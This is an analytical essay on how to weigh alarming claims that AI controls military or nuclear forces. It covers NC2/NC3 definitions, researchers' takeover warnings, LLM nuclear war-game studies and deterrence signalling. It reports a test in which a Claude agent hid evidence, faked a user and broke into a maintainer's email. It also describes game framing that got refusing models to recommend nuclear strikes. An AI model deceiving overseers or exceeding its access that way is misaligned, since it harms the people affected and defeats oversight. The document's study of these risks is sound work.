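# Judging alarming statements about AI control of military and nuclear forces against evidence of real programmes

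## What it can mean to say that AI controls a military system

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks such as recognising objects in pictures, forecasting events or choosing between options. It often learns to do this from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Armed forces use it to analyse intelligence, plan operations and predict when machines will break. States with nuclear weapons must also decide how far to use it in the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders to missiles, submarines and bombers. AI researchers, generals and heads of government all discuss this publicly, and some of their statements are alarming.

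An alarming remark may reflect a real project, or only the speaker's fears or desire to frighten someone. Analysts try to tell these apart through open-source assessment, which means reaching judgements from public material such as speeches, budgets, contracts, journals, satellite imagery and news. This is hard to start because the terms are so imprecise that two people can agree on every fact about a weapon system and still disagree about whether AI controls it.

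### Authority and equipment

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) is by Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Following US doctrine, it distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2) from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC2 is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons through established lines of command. NC3 is the means of exercising that authority, mainly equipment such as radars, radios, satellites and computers, but also facilities, procedures and people. *Primer The United States Nuclear Command Control and Communications NC3 Operations* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, calls NC3 the "nervous system" of the nuclear forces.

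The E-6B aircraft illustrates the difference between NC3 and NC2. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of a 2020 handbook, describes it as a flying command post that can launch land-based Minuteman III missiles as a backup to the control centres on the ground. The crew has the equipment to launch the missiles but no authority to do so on its own judgement, because any use of nuclear weapons requires the president's explicit authorisation. Adding AI to the aircraft's message-handling system would therefore change NC3 but not NC2. NC2 would change if the president signed an order letting the crew decide for itself, even if the equipment stayed the same.

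NC3 is also very large. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites estimates of more than 200 separate US systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Shanahan puts the Air Force's share at over 100. The statement "AI is entering NC3" could therefore be true even if AI were used only in one maintenance database.

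Official writers don't separate authority from equipment as neatly as the definitions suggest. Shanahan lists five functions under NC2. The Department of Defense lists the same five as functions that NC3 performs, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007) also assigns them to the equipment. These accounts hardly conflict, because people exercise authority through equipment and each function involves both. But a sentence like "AI will support an NC2 function" leaves open whether anybody's authority changes.

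Other countries may not use the two terms at all. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) granted that the distinction can seem pedantic to foreign officials, whose countries all organise nuclear decisions somewhat differently from the United States. He still thinks the newest AI models make the distinction more important, because they can affect authority and equipment in different ways.

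### Where AI could go

The definitions below are shortened from Shanahan's. Most of the possible uses come from *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), by Lin, a Stanford scholar of technology and security, and from *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), a technical primer by Mishra and Reiner.

| Function | What it covers | What AI could do there |
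|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces | Predict which parts are about to fail; flag personnel records for a human reviewer |
| Planning | Writing and revising plans for using the weapons | Find the best flight path for a cruise missile, long before any conflict |
| Situation monitoring | Gathering and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events | Merge data from radars, satellites and other sensors into one picture |
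| Decision-making | Assessing, reviewing and consulting on whether to use the weapons | Draw up possible courses of action for commanders |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to fire, stop, destroy or disable weapons | Route an order over whichever links survive an attack; at the extreme, issue the order itself |

The risk varies greatly across these rows. Lin's tests for a lower-risk use include whether mistakes would have minor consequences and whether people have time to check the output. Predictive maintenance passes both tests, while advice on how to respond to an attack that may be minutes away fails both.

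In September 2025, two well-informed sources seemed to disagree about how much AI is already used in nuclear systems. Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or its formal nuclear command and control (NC2) procedures. Mishra and Reiner wrote that automation and AI had been integral to nuclear systems for decades. One of their examples was Pathfinder, software that merges data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks on North America.

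Most of this conflict is probably about words. Mishra and Reiner count old rule-based missile-warning software as AI, along with "expert systems", programs that imitate a specialist's judgement by applying stored knowledge. Shanahan seems to have newer learning systems in mind, and the word "directly" lets him exclude software in adjacent systems that only feeds information to the nuclear ones. But some of the conflict is about evidence. Mishra and Reiner do not clearly separate what AI tools do from what they might do. For example, they write that language programs "could be and often are applied" to reading communications for signs of danger. The safer starting point is Lin's blunter statement, three months earlier, that the public does not know how any particular state uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control.

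### Four claims in one phrase

In its weakest sense, "AI control" can mean that AI informs a human decision. Software sorts radar returns or summarises reports, and a person interprets them and decides what to do.

A stronger claim is that AI recommends the decision. For example, the software might report that an attack is under way and propose a response. Informing and recommending both count as decision support, meaning software that sorts, summarises or recommends while a person decides. Lin explains why decision support may not always be safe. A fully automated chain could start with satellite and radar data and end with a confident recommendation to the national leader, with no person in between. The leader would still decide, so this would technically satisfy the pledges of human control that several nuclear states have made. But the leader would know only what the software reported,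 and people tend to defer to computers, a habit known as automation bias.

Lin also cites a real false alarm from November 1979, when a training tape got into an operational US warning computer. A realistic training tape contains the same sensor data that a real attack would generate, so catching the error took someone who could use information other than the sensor data. Lin argues that an AI assigned to merge all that data would almost certainly have reported a real attack.

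Delegated launch authority goes further, allowing a subordinate or a machine to release nuclear weapons without a fresh order from the leader. If a machine held this authority, the leader would set the conditions in advance and the software would judge whether they were met. The usual example is Perimeter, the Soviet-built system for ordering retaliation if an attack has killed the leadership. According to Lin, there has been no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision, and the image of someone giving ChatGPT the launch codes is a caricature. The first claim depends heavily on which proposals he counts as serious.

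Saying that AI controls a military system can also mean that it has taken control against its owners' wishes. Shanahan touches on this in a note about AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals with little or no supervision. He fears that several agents working together might pursue objectives "beyond or contrary to human-defined boundaries".

A state can intend for AI to inform decisions, recommend actions or fire on delegated authority, but it can't intend for AI to disobey it. Lin observes that no nation has an interest in AI that runs away from human control. A warning that AI may seize the missiles is therefore not a claim about any government's plans, and searching defence budgets would neither confirm nor refute it. The relevant evidence is how AI models behave and what people have connected them to. A government's sincere promise to keep humans in charge doesn't answer the warning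 either, because the worry is that the government will lose the ability to keep that promise.

AI can inform nuclear decisions without anyone intending it to. Shanahan describes language models used well outside nuclear systems, whose output ends up in assessments that eventually reach nuclear decision-makers. Those leaders may not know that AI contributed to what they are reading. In his 2026 remarks, he suggested that the most consequential risks may come from this indirect influence and from faster decisions, more than from direct authority over weapons. If he is right, AI could be influencing nuclear decisions even where an analyst finds no nuclear AI programme.

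It also matters which weapons a speaker has in mind. Lin imagines an AI with authority to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites. That AI would control a military system in the fullest sense but have no role in nuclear command. Even so, a rival that relied on those satellites for its nuclear forces might see their loss as a strategic threat, which would raise the risk of nuclear war.

### Six kinds of remark

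Speakers also differ in what they are asserting. Suppose a general tells reporters, "AI will control the missiles when the president says so." The sentence has at least six readings.

- As a prediction, it means that some president eventually will say so. Shanahan makes a real prediction when he writes that AI will probably enter NC3 systems over the next decade. He can do so consistently while seeing no evidence that any state now intends it.
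- The general may be giving a warning: one person's word is all that stands between a machine and the missiles, and that is too little. People who warn describe a bad outcome in the hope of preventing it. The Nobel laureates who met in Rome in July 2026 were doing this when they declared that "we are embarking on an equally dangerous AI race", a line that appears in the Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations*.
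- Perhaps it is a proposal. The president ought to have this option, and Congress ought to pay for it. The word to look for is "should", as in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, whose authors list the US offices that should jointly write rules on AI risk in NC3.
- To an adversary who hopes to kill the president before any order goes out, the same words are a threat: the president can hand over to the software first. A threat can work even if no such software exists, provided the adversary believes in it.
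- It could be a description of existing work. The software is in place, engineers have tested it, and it needs only an order. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, offer real descriptions of this sort, for instance that the Pentagon has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.
- With the stress on "when the president says so", it becomes a denial. The president has said no such thing, so no machine controls anything.

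When a general is quoted as saying that AI controls a military system, the reporter's question and the general's next sentence would usually clarify what "control" means. A clipped quotation omits both and leaves the word ambiguous. If the general was talking about a program that sorts radar returns and starts running once the president signs off, the statement is true but describes something fairly routine.

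Only the description asserts outright that something exists, though a threat implies it. A prediction or a warning is compatible with there being nothing at all. A proposal is even mild evidence against, since people seldom call for what they know they already have. (They may not know, of course, if the work is secret.)

### What a programme looks like

A programme is an organised effort with an owner, money, people and a stated requirement, unlike an idea or a study. If it gets far enough, the system is tested and then fielded, meaning that working units receive it. NC3 has all of these features. By the Department of Defense's account, the military departments, the nuclear force commanders and the defence agencies manage it. Presidential directives set its requirements, which officials have turned into measurable criteria and check through exercises and tests. Trained and cleared staff operate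 it. Congress funds it, and its command aircraft are in service.

At the proposal stage, the Federation of American Scientists' risk rules came with suggested owners and little else. Other cases fall between a proposal and a working system. Mishra and Reiner quote a 2025 statement by US Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, that it "requires data scientists with expertise in AI" and sees opportunities to move toward adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture. This work has an owner and a stated need but still lacks staff, so it could fairly be called the beginnings of a programme, but not a system. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp had the impression that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though some work continued, such as AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

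These signs show that people are building something, but not what it is for. Capability is what a system can do; programme intent is what the people who direct and fund it mean it to do, including which decisions they mean to hand to a machine. Software that ranks strike options for a staff officer could, with some modification, send its top choice straight to a launcher. That possibility doesn't prove a plan to automate launch, just as the E-6B's equipment doesn't prove a plan to let its crew start a war. Intent doesn't prove capability either, since a government may badly want an automated system and fail to build one that works.

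Intent is unusually hard to judge from outside when a system uses AI. In past arms control, satellites could show a rival building silos and submarines. Lin points out that no photograph shows what code a computer is running, and a determined state could disguise the code's purpose even from inspectors in the room. When a written requirement becomes public, it is therefore better evidence of intent than a photograph of the building.

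### "Super Intelligence" in US documents

Anyone looking for these signs in recent US documents may find "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they expect "artificial intelligence" or "AI". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal agencies to make this substitution. In the technology industry "superintelligence", usually one word, means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) says in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that the range of technologies covered stays the same. The definition may change, since Trump also asked the White House science adviser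 to draft a new one for Congress.

A budget line for "Super Intelligence in missile warning" might therefore pay for the same pattern-recognition software as the year before. Older statutes, contracts and grants keep the word "AI" unless someone amends them, and agencies use both terms. Giella found a State Department page that presents an initiative as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times further down. An analyst who searched for only one of the terms could wrongly conclude that AI spending fell after September 2026, or that a new superintelligence programme had begun. The legal definition covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which is broad enough to include software that informs a commander, software that advises one, and a machine with authority to fire.

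## What AI researchers' warnings and war-game experiments show

People who build AI models watch them during training, test versions that the public never sees and hear what worries their colleagues. When one of them reports that a model lied to its testers, that is first-hand evidence of what AI can do. But they learn very little about defence ministries from this work. A training engineer in San Francisco isn't told which decisions the Russian general staff means to automate. An engineer on a military contract might know what one customer has asked for, and only that knowledge would make them a valuable witness to military plans.

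Readers can judge most remarks quickly by asking whether the speaker would have said the same thing if no military programme existed. If so, the remark is not evidence that one exists, even if it is entirely true.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, he had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that self-improving systems would soon "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". He accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he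 complained that their safety work is too weak for the competitive pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies deciding alone to build such systems.

Coxon is well placed to report what his colleagues believe and to make informed forecasts of what models will do. But the passages the press quoted mention no weapon, ministry or military programme.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that Coxon left two months before his equity in the company would have vested. His willingness to give it up is good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show that he is right about the end of the decade.

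Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (getting models to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with him. Fortune (2026) quotes his personal estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans is "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. The remark about the missing plan is stronger evidence than the estimate, because Hubinger is in a position to know whether a plan exists and the admission embarrasses his employer. The estimate is a judgement that can't be checked against past cases. It also concerns future systems, since the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that he considers current models low-risk. Neither remark concerns armed forces.

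Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, also backed Coxon. Agreement among several people at one company is evidence of opinion inside it, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk itself, because they have presumably seen the same models and heard the same arguments.

None of this explains how the killing would happen. Biddle (2026) complained in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the details were still vague, beyond speculation about a new bioweapon or a mass of AI agents hacking vital infrastructure. Neither would require a government to have given AI weapons.

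Paul Christiano gave a more precise warning in November, when he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots". He mentioned the US military only to illustrate how powerful these systems would be, saying that even Donald Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the military.

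Paul Christiano's estimates cover different periods and outcomes. He puts the chance of AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives his estimate for the next year alone as about 10%. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. The 1 in 3 and 10% estimates are consistent because a system could be powerful enough to overthrow a government and not do it.

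His evidence came from how models behave. Field retells his account of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid evidence of its actions, created a fake user to vouch for the code and broke into the maintainer's email. The test is directly relevant to whether AI might act against its owners' wishes.

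Christiano came closest to a claim about a state when he told Patel that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence. That warning is about what China could steal, and he could have made it without knowing of any Chinese military project.

### When a speaker disputes the reading

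Axios's *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

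Much of the dispute is over what "turning over decisions" means. Someone can approve of a car that brakes automatically for a child, which is a life-critical decision, without endorsing government by machine. The employees' reported view also mixes a prediction ("will") with a proposal ("should"). We would need Amodei's original words and the questions he was answering to settle who read him correctly. His reply doesn't settle it, because any chief executive would want to disown the harsher reading. Whoever is right, the dispute is about how society should be governed, and an analyst can't learn anything about a weapons programme from it.

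### War games with language models

Other researchers have had large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, make the decisions in imaginary crises and counted how often they resort to nuclear weapons. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Payne (2026), at King's College London, ran the one that made headlines, reported in *AI Arms and Influence*. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) followed in August with a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, and the company Scale AI.

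| | Rivera and colleagues | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Eight US and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2 |
| Task | Eight copies of one model lead eight invented countries | Two players lead rival nuclear powers | A model advises one real state on a single decision |
| Scenarios | 3: neutral, after an invasion, after a cyberattack | 7 crises, some with deadlines | 76 on escalation, 75 on other nuclear policy |
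| Menu | 27 actions | 30 actions | 5 options in escalation scenarios |
| Length | 14 turns per simulation | 21 games, 329 turns in all | About 380,000 answers |
| Nuclear use | "In rare cases" | Tactical use in 95% of games, all-out nuclear war in 3 games | Under 2% of escalation answers |

The two states in Payne's war game loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assesses the situation, forecasts its opponent's move, announces an intention and then privately chooses an action, which may differ from the one it announced. Both sides move at the same time. The available actions range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

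In 95% of Payne's games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which can be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. In the same percentage of games, at least one side crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use, meaning a limited strike on a military target. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), puts signalling in its headline and mentions nuclear use further down.

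The figure for nuclear use may be somewhat too high because it seems to count every action from that rung of the ladder upwards, including two threats to destroy cities that involve no strike. Under the game's accident rule, a nuclear-level move also has a 5% to 15% chance of landing one to three rungs higher than the model chose, so a threat can turn into a strike. At least one accident happened in 86% of games. Gemini chose one of the three all-out nuclear wars. The accident rule produced the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, yet Payne's results table still lists all-out war for GPT-5.2 in 14% of its games.

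*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes the models as reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". The figure is actually the share of games, and each game contains many decisions. Payne's 21 games had 329 turns in total and two players, which averages about 31 decisions per game. If every decision had an independent 9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 95% of games (1 − 0.91³¹) would include at least one strike. Decisions in a crisis aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a high rate per game can come from a much lower rate per decision.

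The same arithmetic explains part of the gap between Payne's result and that of Jensen and colleagues, whose figure of under 2% is a share of single answers. At 2% per decision, nearly half of games as long as Payne's would still include a nuclear strike. The choice of model can't fully explain the rest of the gap, because both studies tested GPT-5.2.

### How the rules shape the result

Payne's scoring rewards escalation. The side that takes the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough lead wins the game. Threats against cities earn little until someone crosses the nuclear threshold, so a player who wants the full benefit of such a threat has a reason to cross it. The models didn't receive these scores, but they did receive the changes in territory after each turn.

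The scenario texts also encourage escalation. In one, failing to strike first means "certain destruction". In another, "all options must be considered" when the alternative is national annihilation. In the games with deadlines, whoever held more territory at the end won. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in all of those games, but in only 17% of the open-ended ones.

Still, the rules don't fully explain the models' behaviour, since under the same rules Claude never went to all-out nuclear war and Gemini chose to. The menu of actions also included eight ways to back down, from a symbolic concession to surrender, and no model took one, even when it was losing. Payne reasonably finds this "somewhat alarming", though a concession also loses ground under the scoring.

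Researchers sometimes choose a setup because models would otherwise refuse to take part. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models would not answer when asked directly about launching nuclear weapons, but all nine answered once the question became a move in an academic game. The game's first nine rounds follow a script of rising tension. Only the model's side has nuclear weapons, and a launch eliminates the opponent and ends the game. Jensen and colleagues note that the paper also found some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a test built around a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the scenario was about coercion.

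Jensen and colleagues put every prompt to every model five times in identical wording, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. A staff officer who asked the same question twice and got opposite advice would have good reason to distrust both answers. Models also chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea, compared with about 10% when advising the United States. The researchers point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

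### From the game to the command post

Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice questions leave out options a leader would have in a real crisis, such as asking for more information, consulting allies or sending the adversary a private message. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 cases. They also warn that a deployed model, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently and needs separate testing. Rivera and colleagues make a similar concession about their prompts, but add that real operators would also give a model goals and historical background, so the results may still be some evidence of the risks. That seems a fair reason to test military systems, but it can't show how often a particular system would fail.

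The experiments reveal even less about how people behave. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that war games exist to study human judgement under pressure, so a game between language models yields data only about language models. They aren't surprised that the models escalate. They think the text the models learn from is a plausible explanation, though they admit that nobody can easily check it. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or stop a nuclear war once it has begun. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them.

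Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't support a New York Post headline's claim that AI is more warlike than people. Some evidence for that claim comes from an earlier US–China war game, cited by Jensen and colleagues, which had no nuclear options and in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

None of these studies shows what a government intends. Payne ran commercial models through a game of his own design, and would have got the same 95% even if every nuclear power had banned AI from its command posts. He told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that militaries already use models to advise strategists. Those remarks rest on his knowledge of the field, since his experiment couldn't have established either.

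These papers give leads about real programmes in their introductions. Rivera and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report from July 2023 that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models on military planning in a simulated conflict. A colonel on the team said the military could deploy the technology "in the very near term". Rivera and colleagues also name Palantir and Scale AI as companies building decision systems of this kind for the US government. An analyst could follow those leads to a contract or a budget line, but could not do so from a model's escalation score.

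### Whether leaders would hand over the decision

AI Frontiers' commentary argues that leaders will never let AI decide on nuclear war. Its technical reasons are that an enemy could feed the system false data and that there is no record of past nuclear wars from which a model could learn. But its main argument is political. People who rise to lead a country trust their own judgement and won't give away the most important decision of their lives, and dictators are even less likely to. In China, launch authority rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party.

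According to the commentary, there is also little military need for AI in nuclear decisions. AI is useful for finding and striking thousands of moving targets, as in the 2026 war with Iran, whereas nuclear weapons mostly have large targets that planners picked long ago. The commentary also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which was for AI in nuclear decisions. Unlike a war game, this study provides evidence about real programmes, because a programme of this kind might have appeared in the requests. However, it covers only what the military published, and militaries have an obvious reason to keep nuclear command secret.

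The political argument is persuasive for a leader who expects to be alive and in charge, but weaker for one who fears dying in the first minutes of a war. Such a leader might set up automatic retaliation without doubting their own judgement. The Soviet Union had that fear in mind when it built Perimeter. So "never" is too strong, though the commentary is probably right that no leader wants a chatbot's permission to fire.

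In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI could bring on a nuclear war even if no one hands it control. They say it could amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and flood decision-makers with information in a crisis. Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Lin is the Stanford scholar who warned that leaders may know only what their software shows them.

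The AI Frontiers commentary agrees with much of this. It warns that AI-made images have already misled heads of state, including some of nuclear-armed countries, and that manoeuvring missiles could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. It disagrees mainly about advice, arguing that leaders wouldn't blindly follow a machine against their own judgement. But Shanahan's point about indirect influence applies here, since a leader forms that judgement from reports that AI may have helped to write.

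Something close to this seems to have happened in spring 2026. Biddle retells a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle thinks the model almost misled the United States into starting a war with China. The model had no part in nuclear command and no authority over any weapon.

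## What remarks by officials and officers show

A general who commands nuclear forces knows things that no AI researcher does, including what his staff have asked industry to build. He also has reasons to shade the truth. Part of his job is to frighten adversaries, reassure allies and persuade legislators to pay for equipment, and his remarks can serve those purposes even if the systems he describes don't exist.

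### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make falsely without penalty. Suppose a government secretly automating its missiles would boast about it 60% of the time, and a government without such a programme would make the same boast 50% of the time because it likes to be feared. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, meaning the boast is only 1.2 times as probable if the programme exists as if it doesn't. An analyst who had put the chance of a programme at 10% should raise it to about 12%.

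A costly signal is a statement or act that would be expensive for a speaker who did not mean it. If 30% of governments with a programme would send such a signal, but only 3% of those without one, the likelihood ratio is ten and the same analyst should move from 10% to about 53%. (All these numbers are invented.)

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), distinguished two ways of making a signal costly. A leader can tie their own hands by making a public commitment, which brings punishment at home only if they break it. A leader can also sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which costs money whatever happens next.

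Simple algebra shows how each method discourages bluffing. Let *v* be what a bluffer gains if the adversary gives way, and *p* the chance that it does. With a sunk cost *k*, bluffing is worthwhile only if *pv* > *k*. With tied hands, the bluffer is punished only when the adversary stands firm, so bluffing is worthwhile if *pv* > (1 − *p*)*a*, where *a* is the punishment for backing down. In Fearon's own model, the adversary's willingness to give way also depends on what it infers from the signal. Leaders in his model never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. He admitted that real leaders don't always behave this way.

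Imbrie, Daniels and Toner extended the list to four and applied it to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The examples below adapt theirs to military systems.

| Type of signal | When the sender pays | Military AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only for breaking the commitment | A president publicly promises that no machine will ever order a nuclear launch |
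| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens afterwards | A defence ministry builds expensive facilities for testing AI before fielding any |
| Instalment costs | Gradually, for as long as the commitment lasts | A state lets outsiders check some of its military AI every year |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though later benefits can offset the price | A ministry pays extra for models whose workings operators can inspect, then has fewer failures |

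A public promise does little to tie a leader's hands on software, because the leader suffers for breaking it only if somebody notices, and outsiders can't see what code a command post is running. A president could secretly break a promise to keep AI out of launch decisions by updating software, but would find it hard to send troops secretly into a country after promising to keep them out. So a public pledge about nuclear AI is less credible than the same leader's pledge about troops, unless the leader also agrees to some form of checking.

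### Whether a state gains by sounding alarming

People may not believe a leader who threatens a suicidal nuclear strike, because they expect the leader to reconsider at the last moment. Automating the launch would be an extreme way for the leader to commit to the strike in advance, because a computer wouldn't call it off unless someone had programmed it to.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automation makes threats more effective. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Everyone first read a vague public warning from Vladimir Putin against using missiles or strike aircraft on Russian forces there, then an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. Some read that a human would decide on the launch, and others that Russian AI would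 launch automatically when warning systems detected a NATO attack.

The researchers surveyed two samples of the public and one of members of parliament (MPs). Respondents to the first survey read an explicit statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The later two surveys omitted this statement, which made them a harder test. Each MP read both kinds of explicit threat, in random order. The table shows the added effect of automation.

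| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | About 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for defying it | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
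| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | About 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The MPs were more willing to give way to the automated threat, although they thought it no more likely to end in a nuclear strike. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their own estimates when a machine was involved, or may have found backing down easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them.

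Among MPs, making the threat explicit raised opposition to defying Putin by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating it added another 0.18. Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia. In the first public survey, they made people see Russia as more dangerous and made them more willing to raise defence spending and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons.

These results probably overstate what a government would gain from an announcement alone. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. A real target would have only the announcement to go on and would have doubts about it. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such doubts could make the threat less effective.

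If a threat of automatic retaliation has even a modest effect, a government has a motive to make it whether or not the system exists, so any such threat is weaker evidence that the system exists. But the same effect gives governments a reason to build the system, so an analyst can't assume that every threat is empty.

### Reading a single remark

Some facts about a remark matter more than how frightening it sounds. The most important is whether the speaker has authority over the matter. A commander, unlike a retired colonel on television, can set requirements for a warning system. The audience also matters, because officials tell adversaries, voters and suppliers different things. Several offices have usually reviewed a prepared text, whereas an answer to a shouted question may be improvised. Translation can make a remark sound more certain or menacing. The analyst should also check whether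 anyone with authority has since repeated or withdrawn the remark.

In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, addressed a conference in Omaha for people who build and run the Pentagon's intelligence software. He said that "AI will enhance our decision-making capabilities", and went straight on to say that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". Together, the two remarks describe AI supporting decisions that people make, but the first quoted alone could suggest that the Pentagon wanted AI in nuclear decisions, and the second that it was keeping AI out.

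Cotton also said that his command was exploring every available technology for modernising NC3. He asked for research into unexpected behaviour by AI models and into AI's indirect entry into nuclear decision-making. His remarks are good evidence that the command was interested in AI, since he was in a position to know and the command had a central role in setting NC3's requirements. Because a command can explore something for years without buying it, the remarks are only weak evidence of any particular system. His audience included potential software suppliers, so he had some reason to sound keen. His request for research into the dangers is more informative for that reason, because a speaker who only wanted to promote AI could have left it out.

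General John Hyten, a former head of the command, had said something similar. Rautenbach (2022), in *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command*, quotes his reply when asked about AI in the modernisation of NC3: "I think AI can play an important part." Rautenbach also cites a call for AI experts from a former director of the command's NC3 centre and remarks by James Mattis, a former defence secretary, about AI changing warfare. He infers from these that efforts to bring AI into the military reasonably include NC3, or at least that officials are exploring the idea.

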